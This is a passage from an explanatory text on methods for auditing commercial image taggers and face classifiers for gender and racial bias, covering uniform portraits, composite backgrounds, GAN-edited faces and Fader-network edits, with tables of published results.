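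Photographing twenty people ten times in each of two conditions would produce 400 photographs, which a small team could probably take in a few days. None of the demonstrations described above used nearly that many.

### Different people in the same grey T-shirt

Props can't plausibly change a sitter's race or skull shape. To test how a tagger responds to those traits using photographs, a tester has to compare different people and keep everything else as uniform as possible. The congressional portraits were a rough version of this, but the members chose their own clothes and most were smiling.

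*Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) used a much more tightly controlled set of photographs, the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists made for experiments on how people judge faces. Everyone in it wears the same grey T-shirt and takes the same position in front of the same white background. The study used the 597 portraits with neutral expressions, which show 307 women and 290 men. Of these people, 197 are Black, 183 white, 109 Asian and 108 Latino. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues sent every portrait to six commercial taggers and sorted the tags by theme.

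They counted a portrait as tagged "woman" if it received more feminine than masculine tags, and "man" if it received more masculine than feminine tags. The last column below gives the share of portraits that received at least one tag about attractiveness, such as "pretty" or "handsome".

| Tagger | Different tags used | Tagged as a woman | Tagged as a man | Neither | Attractiveness tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
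| Amazon | 32 | 329 | 67 | 201 | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95 | 128 | 359 | 110 | 72% |
| Google | 48 | 10 | 148 | 439 | 5% |
| Imagga | 54 | 1 | 465 | 131 | 98% |
| Microsoft | 71 | 13 | 434 | 150 | 0% |
| IBM Watson | 75 | 127 | 141 | 329 | 0% |

Imagga's tagger identified only one of the 307 women as a woman. Amazon's erred in the opposite direction, giving masculine tags to fewer than a quarter of the men. All six taggers received identical files, so these differences must come from the taggers themselves. This is the firmest kind of conclusion that uniform portraits allow, and it is a reason not to assume that all image taggers share the same bias.

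The differences between groups of people are just as striking but harder to interpret. Clarifai's tagger gave "cute", "pretty", "sexy" and "attractive" only to women. It gave "intelligent" to 55 people, 53 of them men. The sitter's gender accounted for 44% of the variation in the share of Clarifai's tags that concerned attractiveness. Race accounted for another 7%, with Black sitters receiving the fewest such tags. The odds of getting a Black person's gender right were 0.42 times those for an Asian person with Clarifai's tagger, and 0.57 times with IBM's.

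The T-shirts, background and pose were all alike, so clothing and setting can't explain the differences in tags. But the sitters kept their own hair, and some had stubble, so the portraits don't show that the tagger reacted to gender or race as such. If most of the women had longer hair than most of the men, the tagger may have applied "pretty" because of the hair, as may also have happened with "hairstyle" in the photographs of Congress.

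Another drawback of such plain pictures is that they contain very little to tag. Google's tags for one Asian woman included "eyebrow", "cheek", "chin", "forehead", "jaw" and "neck". Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers used no tags about personality, emotion or occupation. Clarifai's gave an occupation or social role to 7% of the portraits and IBM's to 34%, with tags such as "anchorperson", "careerist" and "thinker". A tester who wanted to know whether women get "nurse" where men get "doctor" would learn almost nothing, because a tag that never appears can't differ between groups, whether or not the tagger is fair.

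Some of the taggers guessed at things the photographs didn't show. Kyriakou and colleagues print the tags for three sample portraits, all of women in the grey T-shirt. Microsoft's tagger gave "necktie" to all three, and Imagga's gave "beard" to two. Such guesses could be revealing, because a tagger without visual evidence may produce whatever tags were common in its training pictures. But they are a poor guide to how it tags an ordinary photograph that includes a room and objects.

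### Accidents and patterns

When the tester photographs the same person again, bone structure, skin and age stay the same, but pose and expression can change unintentionally. If the tester instead photographs different people with the same clothes, lighting and background, all their individual characteristics vary. Taking more pictures helps with both problems, but only up to a point.

Some of the unintended differences are accidental, such as when one sitter blinks in the third shot or one of the 307 women has a scar. These tend to cancel out over enough shots or people, but differences that line up with the comparison remain however much data the tester collects. If a man smirks every time he puts on the wig, he will also smirk in any additional shots, and the tester may report that long hair makes the tagger apply a "smile" tag. Similarly, adding 300 more women, mostly with long hair,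 and 300 more men, mostly with short hair, gives a more precise measurement of the gap in "pretty" but doesn't help explain what causes it.

The smirk is the easier of the two to deal with. The tester can ask for a neutral face, then crop out the hair and have someone who doesn't know which photographs included the wig identify any smiles. With different people, the tester could match each woman to a man with similar hair, but would then need to match their eyebrows, and then their jaws. Each requirement shrinks the set of usable pairs, and at some point the only features left to match are those that make a face look like a woman's or a man's.

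The two designs also work well together. If 20 women and 20 men each pose with the long wig and the short one, the tester can measure how wig length changes each person's tags and then compare that change between the two groups. Only the comparison depends on the women and men being otherwise alike, and at least both groups have been photographed with both kinds of hair.

### How people describe the same portraits

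A difference in how a tagger describes groups in uniform portraits looks worse if a sensible person would have described everyone the same way. In *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) tested whether people do so, using the same 597 portraits. They asked 107 online workers in India and 116 in the United States to describe the content of the pictures, using ten words or short phrases for each. Every portrait received three descriptions from each country.

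The workers' descriptions varied with the race and gender of the person pictured. American workers mentioned race or ethnicity in 58% of their descriptions of Asian men and 62% of those of Asian women, compared with 39% for white men and 28% for white women. Workers in India showed a similar pattern. In both countries, workers were less likely to mention an Asian woman's gender or age than a white woman's, and more likely to comment on the shape of her features, with phrases like "round face". Black men received the fewest judgements, a category that included both "beautiful" and "normal".

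American workers mentioned race with their first word for 15% of the Asian men but only 5% of the white men. Only 3% of American descriptions opened with a guess or opinion about character or mood, but 55% contained one by the tenth word. Otterbacher and colleagues suggest that a shorter task might reduce such biases in data sets. Taggers might show a similar pattern. If so, a service that returns 20 tags would be more likely to include "friendly" or "attractive" than one that returns five, and differences between the two would partly reflect the lengths of their lists.

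Developers train taggers on descriptions that people have written, so these results offer a plausible source for some of the gaps that Kyriakou and colleagues found. That doesn't excuse the gaps, because a tagger that mentions race mainly for people who aren't white treats white people as the default, wherever it learned to do so. The descriptions also show that human answers aren't a neutral standard for judging a tagger. A tester who hires people to choose the right tags for a portrait is likely to get another set of group gaps.

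### The same faces in a garage and a dress shop

For *To “See” is to Stereotype* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2020), some of the same researchers then cut the 597 people out of their white backgrounds and pasted each one into eight scenes, making 4,776 new pictures. They chose four scenes for their feminine associations (a wedding dress shop, a baby's nursery, a home kitchen and a kindergarten classroom) and four for their masculine ones (a mechanic's garage, a professional kitchen, a sports bar and a university classroom).

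This keeps the best part of re-photography. The researchers use the same cut-out each time, so pose and expression can't change at all, and any change in the tags must come from the new background. However, they varied the setting, not the person's gender. Their experiment can show whether a garage changes how a tagger describes a given woman, but testing whether it changes her tags more than a man's again requires comparing different people.

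They collected the tags in December 2019 from the same six services, but dropped Google's after Google removed gender tags in February 2020. The settings had large effects. Clarifai's tagger labelled 128 people as women in the plain portraits, 370 in the dress shop and 17 in the garage. At least 63 of the 370 were men. Amazon's tagger labelled 329 people as women in the plain portraits and none in the garage, where it labelled 208 as men. The setting sometimes changed the tags for clothes as well. IBM's tagger gave a Latino man in the grey T-shirt "stubble" and "actor" against the white background, and "cloak" and "mantilla (women's scarf)" in the dress shop.

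It seems likely that the taggers' results for the garage and the dress shop reflect learned gender stereotypes about those places. A separate group of online workers also rated these two scenes as the most strongly gendered. On a scale from 0 for feminine to 10 for masculine, the median rating was 0 for the dress shop and 9 for the garage.

The other scenes fit less well. The workers rated the sports bar at 7, on the masculine side, but Clarifai's tagger labelled 250 people in it as women, nearly twice as many as on the plain background. It recognised women as well in the bar as in the dress shop. Amazon's tagger labelled more people as men in the nursery than in the plain portraits (148 against 67). The experiment used only one photograph of each scene, so the colours or lighting of that particular bar may have mattered more than its being a bar. Barlas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation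 and recommend using several pictures of each setting. They also acknowledge that their composites can look artificial.

A background can also displace tags about the person, because taggers return a limited number of tags and a garage full of tools uses up many of them. IBM's tagger gave no clear indication of gender for anyone in five of the eight scenes. This displacement complicates one of the main findings, that Amazon's descriptions of women changed more than its descriptions of men in all eight settings. Amazon's tagger had given feminine tags to most women in the plain portraits and masculine tags to few of the men, so the women had more gender tags to lose. In the garage, the share of tags about gender, age and race fell by 12 percentage points for women and by less than 2 points for men. Much of the difference between women and men may therefore reflect how the tagger treated the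 plain portraits.

Comparing each person across the two settings also shows a weakness in the argument about Clarifai. Psychologists have found that people tend to describe someone who fits a stereotype in more abstract terms, such as "doctor" rather than "man in white". In the dress shop, abstract words made up 21.6% of the women's tags and 18% of the men's, which Barlas and colleagues take as a sign that Clarifai's tagger mimics this human habit. But more than half of that gap already existed on the white background. The dress shop raised the women's share by 2.2 points and the men's by 0.6, and the difference between those increases was not statistically significant.

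The researchers see a trade-off between recognising gender accurately and avoiding stereotypes, because Clarifai's tagger was better than the other at recognising gender but its output was also more like that of a person with stereotypes. The study compared only two taggers and used one photograph per scene, so this trade-off is best treated as a hypothesis.

### Face masks in ordinary photographs

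In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, Ilinca Barsan, director of data science at the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson, ran unstaged photographs of people in face masks through the services of Google, Microsoft and IBM. *Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs* (Wiggers, 2020) describes the pictures as self-portraits. Prothom Alo's *Google, IBM, Microsoft AI models fail to curb gender bias* describes them more fully as 265 images of men and 265 of women, including selfies, stock images and office snapshots, with masks ranging from home-made cotton to N95 respirators.

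Google's tagger mistook the mask for duct tape on 28% of the women and 15% of the men, and for facial hair on 27% of the men. Microsoft's tagger labelled the mask a fashion accessory on 40% of the women and 13% of the men. IBM's tagger correctly found a mask on 12% of the men and 5% of the women, and it reported a gag in 23% of the women's pictures.

If the photographs are independent of one another, a gap as large as the one for duct tape would arise by chance between two groups of 265 less than once in a thousand tries. But the women and men were not wearing the same masks. If more of the women had chosen patterned cotton, "fashion accessory" might be a fair description of what was in the picture. If more of the stock images showed women, the two groups would also differ in lighting and pose. Barsan suspected that the models had learned from pictures of women as victims of violence. That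 is possible, but a difference in fabric could also explain the gap.

This test would be easy to stage. A photographer could seat twenty women and twenty men in the same chair and take several shots of each person in the same blue surgical mask, then in the same patterned one. If the tagger still returned "duct tape" more often for the women, the fabric could not be the reason, but their hair or the visible half of their faces might be.

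## Faces generated by a GAN

A sitter may blink or tilt their head between shots, and a wig can't change their age or the shape of their jaw. In principle, a GAN avoids both problems. It generates each face from a list of numbers, and a small change to those numbers can produce what looks like the same person, in the same light, with a beard.

Two teams used GANs to test face-analysis software in 2019. Denton and colleagues, at Google, altered generated faces one feature at a time and recorded whether a smile classifier's output changed. In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, McDuff, Song and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, generated faces of women and men from four racial groups and counted the errors two commercial services made on each group. Only Denton and colleagues made counterfactual pairs, and neither team tested a general image tagger.

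### How a GAN makes a face

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator, G, turns a latent code z, which is a list of random numbers, into a picture G(z). The discriminator, D, takes a picture and returns the probability that it is a real photograph from the training set. At first the generator produces noise, which the discriminator soon learns to reject. Training then repeats two steps many thousands of times:

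1. Take a batch of photographs and a batch of generated pictures, and adjust the discriminator so that it gives the photographs higher probabilities and the generated pictures lower ones.
2. Generate a new batch and adjust the generator so that the discriminator gives its pictures higher probabilities.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each forcing the other to improve. In symbols, the contest is

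min over G, max over D of: mean of log D(x) + mean of log(1 − D(G(z))),

where x is a real photograph. If the discriminator gives every photograph 0.9 and every generated picture 0.1, the total is about −0.21. If it can only guess, and gives everything 0.5, the total falls to about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the lowest value the generator can force, and that it reaches it only when its pictures follow exactly the same distribution as the photographs. Real networks fall short of that.

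The generator learns what faces look like only from how the discriminator's output changes as the generated pictures change. It never receives a photograph. After training, the researchers discard the discriminator and can make as many new faces as they like by giving the generator new random codes.

Early GANs produced small or unstable pictures. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) largely solved this in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. They began training with pictures of 4 by 4 pixels and added layers to both networks until the pictures reached 1,024 by 1,024. The networks therefore learn the overall layout of a face before details such as eyelashes. Both 2019 teams trained their GANs this way, but stopped at 128 by 128 pixels, about the size of a thumbnail.

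Karras and colleagues note that GANs tend to capture only part of the variety in their training pictures, and that their own GAN also copied flaws in those pictures, such as blurring. A tester who uses generated faces may therefore get poor images of a kind of face that is rare in the training set, or none at all.

### From labelled photographs to a beard vector

The same code always produces the same face, and similar codes produce similar faces. But no single number in the code controls whether the face has a beard. The tester has to find an attribute vector, a list of numbers that gives the face a beard when added to the code.

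In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) uses a simple method to compute a "smile" vector, subtracting the average code of unsmiling faces from the average code of smiling ones. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, White found that removing a smile also made the face look more male. White counted 53% of the women in CelebA as smiling but only 40% of the men, so the vector also encoded some femininity. Duplicating pictures until the labels were balanced removed the effect.

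Denton and colleagues also used CelebA, but they found their vectors with a classifier:

1. They trained a progressive GAN on the photographs, with 128 random numbers in each latent code.
2. They trained a third network, called an encoder, to work backwards from a picture to its code. A GAN runs only from code to picture, but CelebA's labels belong to photographs. The encoder learned from generated faces, whose codes the researchers knew, and then supplied approximate codes for the photographs.
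3. For each attribute, they collected the codes of 800 photographs with it and 800 without it. They balanced the labels for smiling and gender so that a beard vector, for example, would not also contain a frown.
4. They trained a linear classifier on 80% of these codes and checked it on the rest. A linear classifier divides the codes with a flat boundary, much as a straight line divides a page, so that most of the bearded faces are on one side.
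5. They took the direction orthogonal to the boundary (at right angles to it) and scaled it to length 1. This is the attribute vector, d.
6. They generated new faces from random codes and altered each one by adding the vector in steps: G(z + i × d), with i running from −1 to 1. Positive steps add the attribute and negative steps remove it.

Suppose a code had only two numbers, the beard vector was (0.6, 0.8) and the boundary ran through (0, 0). The code (0.3, −0.5) would score 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.22, just on the beardless side. Adding half the vector gives (0.6, −0.1), which scores 0.28, and adding all of it gives (0.9, 0.3), which scores 0.78. Adding the whole vector to any code raises its score by 1.

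The orthogonal direction is the shortest route across the boundary, so it changes the code as little as possible, but not necessarily the picture. Denton and colleagues found that their make-up vector sometimes also removed a beard or changed the length of the hair.

A full step is also fairly modest. If the random codes have the usual standard deviation of 1 in every direction, one step puts an average face further along the beard direction than 84% of generated faces. Some clean-shaven faces may end up with little more than stubble.

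Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) developed much the same technique in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. Their flat boundaries separated clear-cut cases of five attributes, including gender and eyeglasses, with more than 95% accuracy. Across all their random faces, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. Editing worked well near the boundary, but beyond a distance of about 5 the face no longer looked like the same person, so a tester who goes that far is comparing what look like two different people.

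Denton and colleagues adapted the idea of training a linear classifier from TCAV, a method for finding directions inside the model under test. They looked for directions in the generator instead, so they needed only the smile classifier's outputs. An outsider could therefore test a commercial tagger the same way.

### What changed the smile classifier's answer

The researchers trained the smile classifier themselves, also on CelebA, and it classified 89% of the photographs correctly. They then generated faces, moved each one a full step along an attribute vector, and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. They chose not to vary CelebA's "Male" label because they considered it harmful to treat it as a visible either-or trait.

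| Attribute added | "Not smiling" became "smiling" | "Smiling" became "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy make-up | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Youth | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Each percentage is a share of the faces that could have changed in that direction. Facial hair made the classifier less likely to label a face as smiling, and make-up made it more likely.

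These numbers depend on how far the researchers moved the faces. The average smile score changed in proportion to the step, so a half step had about half the effect. Lipstick's 16.3% and the goatee's 12.4% can't be used to rank the two attributes, because a step of length 1 may add a lot of lipstick and only a little goatee.

The vectors would be useless if they changed the mouth. Denton and colleagues inspected examples themselves and found that the expression stayed nearly the same for most attributes, including youth and heavy make-up. The vector for high cheekbones did change the mouth, so they set that result aside. They left a larger test with human raters for later.

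The consistency check described earlier, which used faces generated from codes between those of smiling faces, gave the same 98% result for unsmiling faces. This is good evidence that the classifier's answers vary smoothly across the generated faces, but weaker evidence about the beard vector. If a roughly flat boundary separates smiling codes from unsmiling ones, any point between two smiling codes will be on the smiling side.

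A better reason to believe the results about beards and make-up comes from the classifier's errors on real photographs, which Denton and colleagues list in an appendix:

| CelebA photographs | Smiles missed | Smiles wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| With a goatee | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| Without a goatee | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| With heavy make-up | 4.1% | 19.0% |
| Without heavy make-up | 9.8% | 12.3% |
| Labelled young | 6.5% | 13.4% |
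| Not labelled young | 8.2% | 17.7% |

The classifier missed nearly twice as many smiles on people with goatees as on people without them, and it wrongly reported more smiles on people wearing heavy make-up. Both differences match the results on the generated faces. Comparing overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because accuracy was similar for people with goatees (88.6%) and without (89.4%), with missed smiles and wrongly reported smiles largely offsetting each other.

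The photographs don't clearly support the result for age. The classifier reported fewer smiles when generated faces were made younger, but it made fewer errors of both kinds on real photographs of young people. The age vector may have changed something else about the face, or the young people in CelebA may differ from the older ones in ways the vector doesn't reproduce.

The bias probably also came from CelebA. Women smile more often than men in its pictures, so a classifier trained on them can use lipstick as a clue to smiling. The generator, the classifier and the labels all came from these same celebrity photographs, and a smile classifier trained on different data might not share the bias. Denton and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and recommend training the generator on a larger and more diverse set of faces than the one used to train the classifier.

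They also caution against reading cause and effect into the edits. If making a face younger also darkens the hair, the generator has only reproduced a correlation between age and hair colour, and hasn't necessarily learned that ageing turns hair grey. The altered face is therefore not quite the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues had in mind, which requires a causal model.

### A computer-graphics head

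McDuff's first artificial face was a computer-graphics model rather than the output of a GAN. In *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation*, McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor (2018) put a virtual head and torso in a virtual room and sent pictures of it to face detectors from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++. They could vary skin tone, wrinkles, head tilt, head turn, mouth opening and eye closure. The software can change any one of these while keeping the other five exactly the same, which is more control than a photographer or a GAN offers.

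Testing every combination would take far too many pictures, so the researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each test based on earlier results. After every picture, a statistical model estimates how likely each combination of settings is to make the detector fail, and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then picks a combination that looks likely to cause a failure or whose estimate is still uncertain. After 800 samples, this search had found 724 failures, compared with 503 for settings chosen at random.

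The faces that the detectors missed tended to have darker skin and, to a lesser extent, more wrinkles. But after 1,000 samples, this pattern was apparent in the pictures from the Bayesian search and not in the randomly sampled ones. McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor attribute this to the search's efficiency. That may be right, but a search that keeps returning to settings where it has already found failures doesn't produce a representative sample, and could make a pattern look stronger than it is. Random sampling is slower but gives a cleaner experiment, because skin tone varies independently of pose.

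Pose mattered a great deal. The head could turn up to 145 degrees either way, and more than a third of that range is past full profile, where little of the face is visible. Many of the failures to detect a face may therefore have been reasonable.

### Generating eight groups of people

Building realistic graphics models of many different people is slow and expensive, so McDuff and colleagues turned to a conditional GAN the following year. The generator in a conditional GAN receives a label along with the random code. Here, the label specified one of eight combinations of race and gender, such as "South Asian woman". During training, the researchers penalised the generator if a face looked fake or if a separate classifier assigned it to the wrong group.

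The training photographs came from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people. It had no labels for race, so the researchers searched for biographies of the people in it and extracted their nationalities. They then chose countries that they considered relatively uniform in appearance:

- Black: Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa
- South Asian: India, Sri Lanka and Pakistan
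- Northeast Asian: Japan, China, South Korea and Hong Kong
- White: Australia.

Each region supplied 5,000 images, half of men and half of women. The 20,000 images show only 1,367 people, and the 2,500 images of South Asian women show only 96 different women. Nationality is also a rough guide to appearance. South Africa supplied nearly three-quarters of the images for the Black group, although it has sizeable white, Indian and mixed-ancestry minorities.

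To check the generator, the researchers made 50 faces for each of the eight groups and recruited five online workers to label them. For seven of the 400 faces, or 1.75%, most of the workers disagreed with the intended gender. They gave the images an average quality rating of 3.39 on a scale from 0 (no identifiable face) to 5 (indistinguishable from a photograph). The average for each group fell between 3.20 and 3.58, so poor image quality in one group is unlikely to explain large differences in the services' errors.

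McDuff and colleagues conclude that the generator reliably produces the intended race and gender. But they report asking the workers only about gender and quality, so this check doesn't show that the faces in the "South Asian" group look South Asian.

### The two commercial services

The researchers tested face detection and gender classification by IBM and by a smaller company, SightEngine. The table shows the percentage of errors for each group:

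| Service and task | All | Black | South Asian | Northeast Asian | White | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, face detection | 8.05 | 16.9 | 7.63 | 3.96 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 2.27 |
| IBM, gender | 8.26 | 9.00 | 2.13 | 20.0 | 1.87 | 15.8 | 0.27 |
| SightEngine, face detection | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| SightEngine, gender | 2.84 | 3.39 | 0.74 | 5.85 | 1.38 | 5.14 | 0.00 |

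In their discussion, McDuff and colleagues write that both services failed significantly more often on the African and South Asian groups. IBM's face detector fits that description, since it missed Black faces more than four times as often as white ones and South Asian faces twice as often. IBM's gender classifier fits it only partly, because its error rates for South Asian and white faces were nearly the same.

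SightEngine's results mostly contradict the claim. Its detector missed about one face in 770, and all of those were of Northeast Asian men. It missed no Black or South Asian faces. Its gender classifier made fewer errors on South Asian faces than on those of any other group. It made more errors on Black faces than on white ones, but both it and IBM's classifier made the most errors on Northeast Asian faces.

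The gap between men and women is larger than most of the racial gaps. IBM's classifier called 15.8% of the men women, but almost never called a woman a man. Earlier research on real photographs, which McDuff and colleagues cite, found the opposite, with error rates up to seven times higher for women. The services may have changed since, or the generated men may have looked more feminine than photographed men do.

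The human check suggests that the generator may have caused some of the errors. If all seven mismatched faces were meant to be men, they would make up 3.5% of the men in that check, compared with SightEngine's error rate of 5.14% for men. The generator could then account for much of SightEngine's recorded error, but hardly for IBM's 15.8%. McDuff and colleagues suggest that make-up, fringes and a lack of facial hair may have contributed to the errors on Northeast Asian men.

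### Searching for failures among the generated faces

McDuff and colleagues again used Bayesian optimisation, but they added a reward for variety so that the search wouldn't keep finding the same failure. It chooses labels θ that maximise

(1 − α) × L + α × (distance from θ to the nearest earlier example),

where L is 1 if the service makes an error and 0 if it doesn't. With α = 0 the search looks only for errors, and with α = 1 it looks only for variety. The researchers found the most errors at α = 0.6. They report that the search found almost 50% more failures than random sampling.

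According to its caption, the graph used for that comparison has α = 1, a value at which the formula gives errors no weight. Either the caption or the formula is probably misstated.

NeurIPS 2019, the conference that accepted the paper, published the reviewers' comments alongside it. One reviewer raised a more basic objection, calling the search overkill for only eight combinations of race and gender, since a tester could generate a few hundred faces for each and count the errors. The same reviewer asked why the researchers needed a GAN when they could have run the search on their labelled photographs.

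In the published version, McDuff and colleagues added that comparison. The search found gender errors at a 16% higher rate with generated faces than with photographs, partly because it eventually ran out of photographs of the kinds of people the service failed on. The reviewer accepted that a GAN can supply more images, but doubted that they are more varied than the photographs it was trained on.

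Finding failures quickly helps a developer repair a classifier. The researchers trained a gender classifier on 14,000 photographs that included few Black people, and it reached 81% accuracy on separate test images. Adding 800 generated faces that the search had identified as failures to the training set raised its accuracy to 87%, compared with 92% for a classifier trained on the balanced photographs. The failures therefore seem to reflect real weaknesses, but 800 randomly chosen generated faces might also have helped, and the researchers didn't test this.

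A search for failures is less suited to measuring gaps between groups, because it over-samples the faces that cause errors. The IBM detection results suggest that this affected the error table. The overall rate of 8.05% is much closer to the men's rate than to the women's, which implies that nearly two-thirds of the faces were of men. If the search also chose a larger share of men in some racial groups than in others, part of the apparent gap between those groups could come from the difference between men and women.

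### Altering a face and comparing crowds

Denton and colleagues compare a face with an altered version of itself, so they can calculate a flip rate. Features the vector doesn't change, such as the tilt of the head, can't explain a change in the smile classifier's output. McDuff and colleagues compare a group of generated Black faces with a group of generated white faces. These faces aren't paired, so the researchers can't calculate a flip rate.

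In that respect, McDuff's error table is more like the congressional portraits than Denton's experiment. The generator learned each group's appearance from photographs of well-known people, and it may also have learned how those people wear their hair or make-up. If the white women in the photographs smiled more, the generated ones probably do too. Generating another 10,000 faces would reproduce these differences.

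A tester could get closer to counterfactual pairs from a conditional GAN by keeping the random code fixed and changing only the label. But the training that McDuff and colleagues describe doesn't reward the generator for keeping the same pose, expression or hair when the label changes, so the tester would have to check each pair.

Researchers still compare crowds of generated faces. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran three gender classifiers on faces made by text-to-image models, which draw pictures from written descriptions. One classifier, DeepFace, correctly identified as women 68.7% of the "happy" women drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. The study treats such gaps as discrimination by the classifiers, but the image model may have contributed by drawing unhappy women with more masculine features.

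In the same study, DeepFace identified 18.5% of the "unintelligent" women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 65.0% of those generated by another model. The classifier was the same, so the difference must come from the pictures the two models produced.

For testing image taggers, Denton's method is the more promising of the two, because it produces pairs of pictures and requires only the system's output. But the 2019 experiment measured the equivalent of a single tag, "smile", on thumbnail-sized faces. Like the portraits in grey T-shirts, such pictures contain little that would lead a tagger to return "nurse" or "doctor", so testing those tags requires pictures that show more than a face.

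## Edited photographs sent to commercial taggers

In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen apply Denton's idea of altering a face by degrees to general-purpose taggers with thousands of tags. They collected tens of thousands of photographs of people at work, which include uniforms, tools and rooms and so give a tagger far more to describe than a thumbnail of a face does. They edited the faces to look more feminine or masculine, or more Black or white, and sent the edited photographs to the taggers of Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai.

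### How a Fader network edits a face

The editing tool builds on the design in *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017). An encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that code and a label such as "male" or "female". The original version compresses a face image of 256 by 256 pixels into a code of 2,048 numbers.

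No training set shows the same person as a man and as a woman, so the network has no examples of the change to learn from. Instead, it is trained to rebuild each photograph from its code and its true label. With this training alone, the decoder would learn to ignore the label, because the code already contains everything it needs, including the person's apparent gender. Changing the label would then have no effect on the photograph.

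Lample and colleagues solve this with an adversarial step. They add a discriminator, but whereas a GAN's discriminator looks at pictures, this one looks at the code and tries to work out the label. The encoder and decoder train together to minimise

mean of ‖Dec(Enc(x), a) − x‖² − λ × log P(wrong label | Enc(x)).

The first term is the squared difference between the rebuilt picture and the original. In the second, P is the probability that the discriminator gives to the wrong label. If the discriminator is nearly certain of the right label and gives the wrong one 0.01, then −log P is 4.6. If it can only guess, and gives each label 0.5, −log P falls to 0.69. The encoder therefore does better by removing whatever in the code gives away the person's gender, and the decoder then has to get that information from the label. (The encoder can't fool the discriminator into being wrong every time,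 because the discriminator keeps learning and would simply reverse its answers.)

The number λ sets the balance between the two aims. If it is too high, the encoder throws away too much and the pictures are blurry, and if it is too low, the label has little effect. Lample and colleagues raised λ slowly from 0 to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 rounds of training, and found this gradual increase critical.

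After training, the user encodes a photograph, changes the label and decodes the result. The training labels were all yes or no, but the decoder accepts any number, so the user can make a face slightly or strongly masculine. The network is named after this control, which works like a fader on a sound engineer's mixing desk.

Some edits look more natural than others. Lample and colleagues asked people whether pictures were real photographs or computer-made fakes. People judged about 90% of the real photographs to be real, and 79% of the faces whose mouths the network had opened or closed, but only 45% of those where it had added or removed glasses and 31% of those where it had changed the smile. These ratings don't cover edits to gender or race.

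### Keeping the edit to the face

In Denton's GAN, a single code controls gender, age, hair and everything else. Joo and Kärkkäinen preferred the Fader network because it has a separate input for the sensitive attribute. But this input can still affect other features. Women smile more often than men in CelebA, so a smile is a weak clue to gender. Training therefore pushes the encoder to remove information about the smile along with the other clues. The decoder may then rely on the gender label to determine whether to draw a smile, so moving the slider towards "female" could add one.

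Joo and Kärkkäinen trained the network with extra sliders for attributes that might be correlated with gender or race, such as smiling and age, and kept those sliders fixed while they moved the main one. This controls only for attributes that the researchers thought of and had labels for.

They also used software that marks out the skin of the face. They pasted only the edited skin back into the photograph, so the hair, clothes and background stayed as they were. In a picture with several faces, they edited only the one nearest the centre.

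This second precaution keeps the setting fixed, so if the tag "engineer" disappears from a picture, the cause must lie in the altered skin region. Barlas and colleagues had instead kept the person fixed and changed the setting.

The edits are incomplete. A man whose face becomes more feminine keeps his short hair and tie, and someone whose face becomes darker keeps the same hair and hands. The study therefore measures how taggers respond to part of a person's apparent gender or race, and they may well respond more strongly to the whole. The edits may also create combinations that are rare in a tagger's training pictures, such as a dark face with pale hands, and nobody knows how that affects the tags.

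### The photographs and the slider settings

The researchers took 129 job titles from the website of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and searched Google Images for each one. Many searches returned mostly men or mostly white people, so they searched again with the words "male", "female", "African American", "Asian", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic" added. They discarded pictures without a face. The full collection has 64,500 photographs and more than 300,000 edited versions.

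The researchers trained the gender editor on CelebA, which contains too few Black people to train a race editor. For the race editor, they took lists of celebrities by gender and ethnicity from the website FamousFix and downloaded up to 30 pictures of each person. Another model estimated the race and gender of each face, and the researchers checked its lower-confidence estimates by hand. The race results cover only a range from Black to white, so they can't show how the taggers treat Asian or Latino faces.

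On each slider, 0 is the neutral face, and the training photographs cover the range from −1 to 1. Joo and Kärkkäinen used values from −2 to 2. They made seven evenly spaced versions of each photograph for gender, from feminine to masculine, but only five for race, from Black to white, because five cost less.

### From tag counts to a slope

For each tag, the researchers found the share of photographs that received it at each slider setting. Call this share y(a), where a is the setting. They then divided by the share for the neutral faces:

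z(a) = y(a) / y(0).

The slope b is that of the straight line that best fits z(a) by ordinary least squares. Because the settings are symmetrical around 0, it simplifies to

b = sum of a × z(a) / sum of a².

A slope of −0.15 means that moving the slider by 1 towards "masculine" lowers the tag's frequency by 15% of its frequency on neutral faces. The table below gives invented results for 1,000 photographs at the seven gender settings:

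| Invented case | −2 | −1.33 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tag | 130 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | −0.15 |
| Rare tag | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | −0.15 |
| Rare tag, low neutral count | 13 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | −0.30 |
| Tag that changes only beyond the training range | 130 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 70 | −0.12 |

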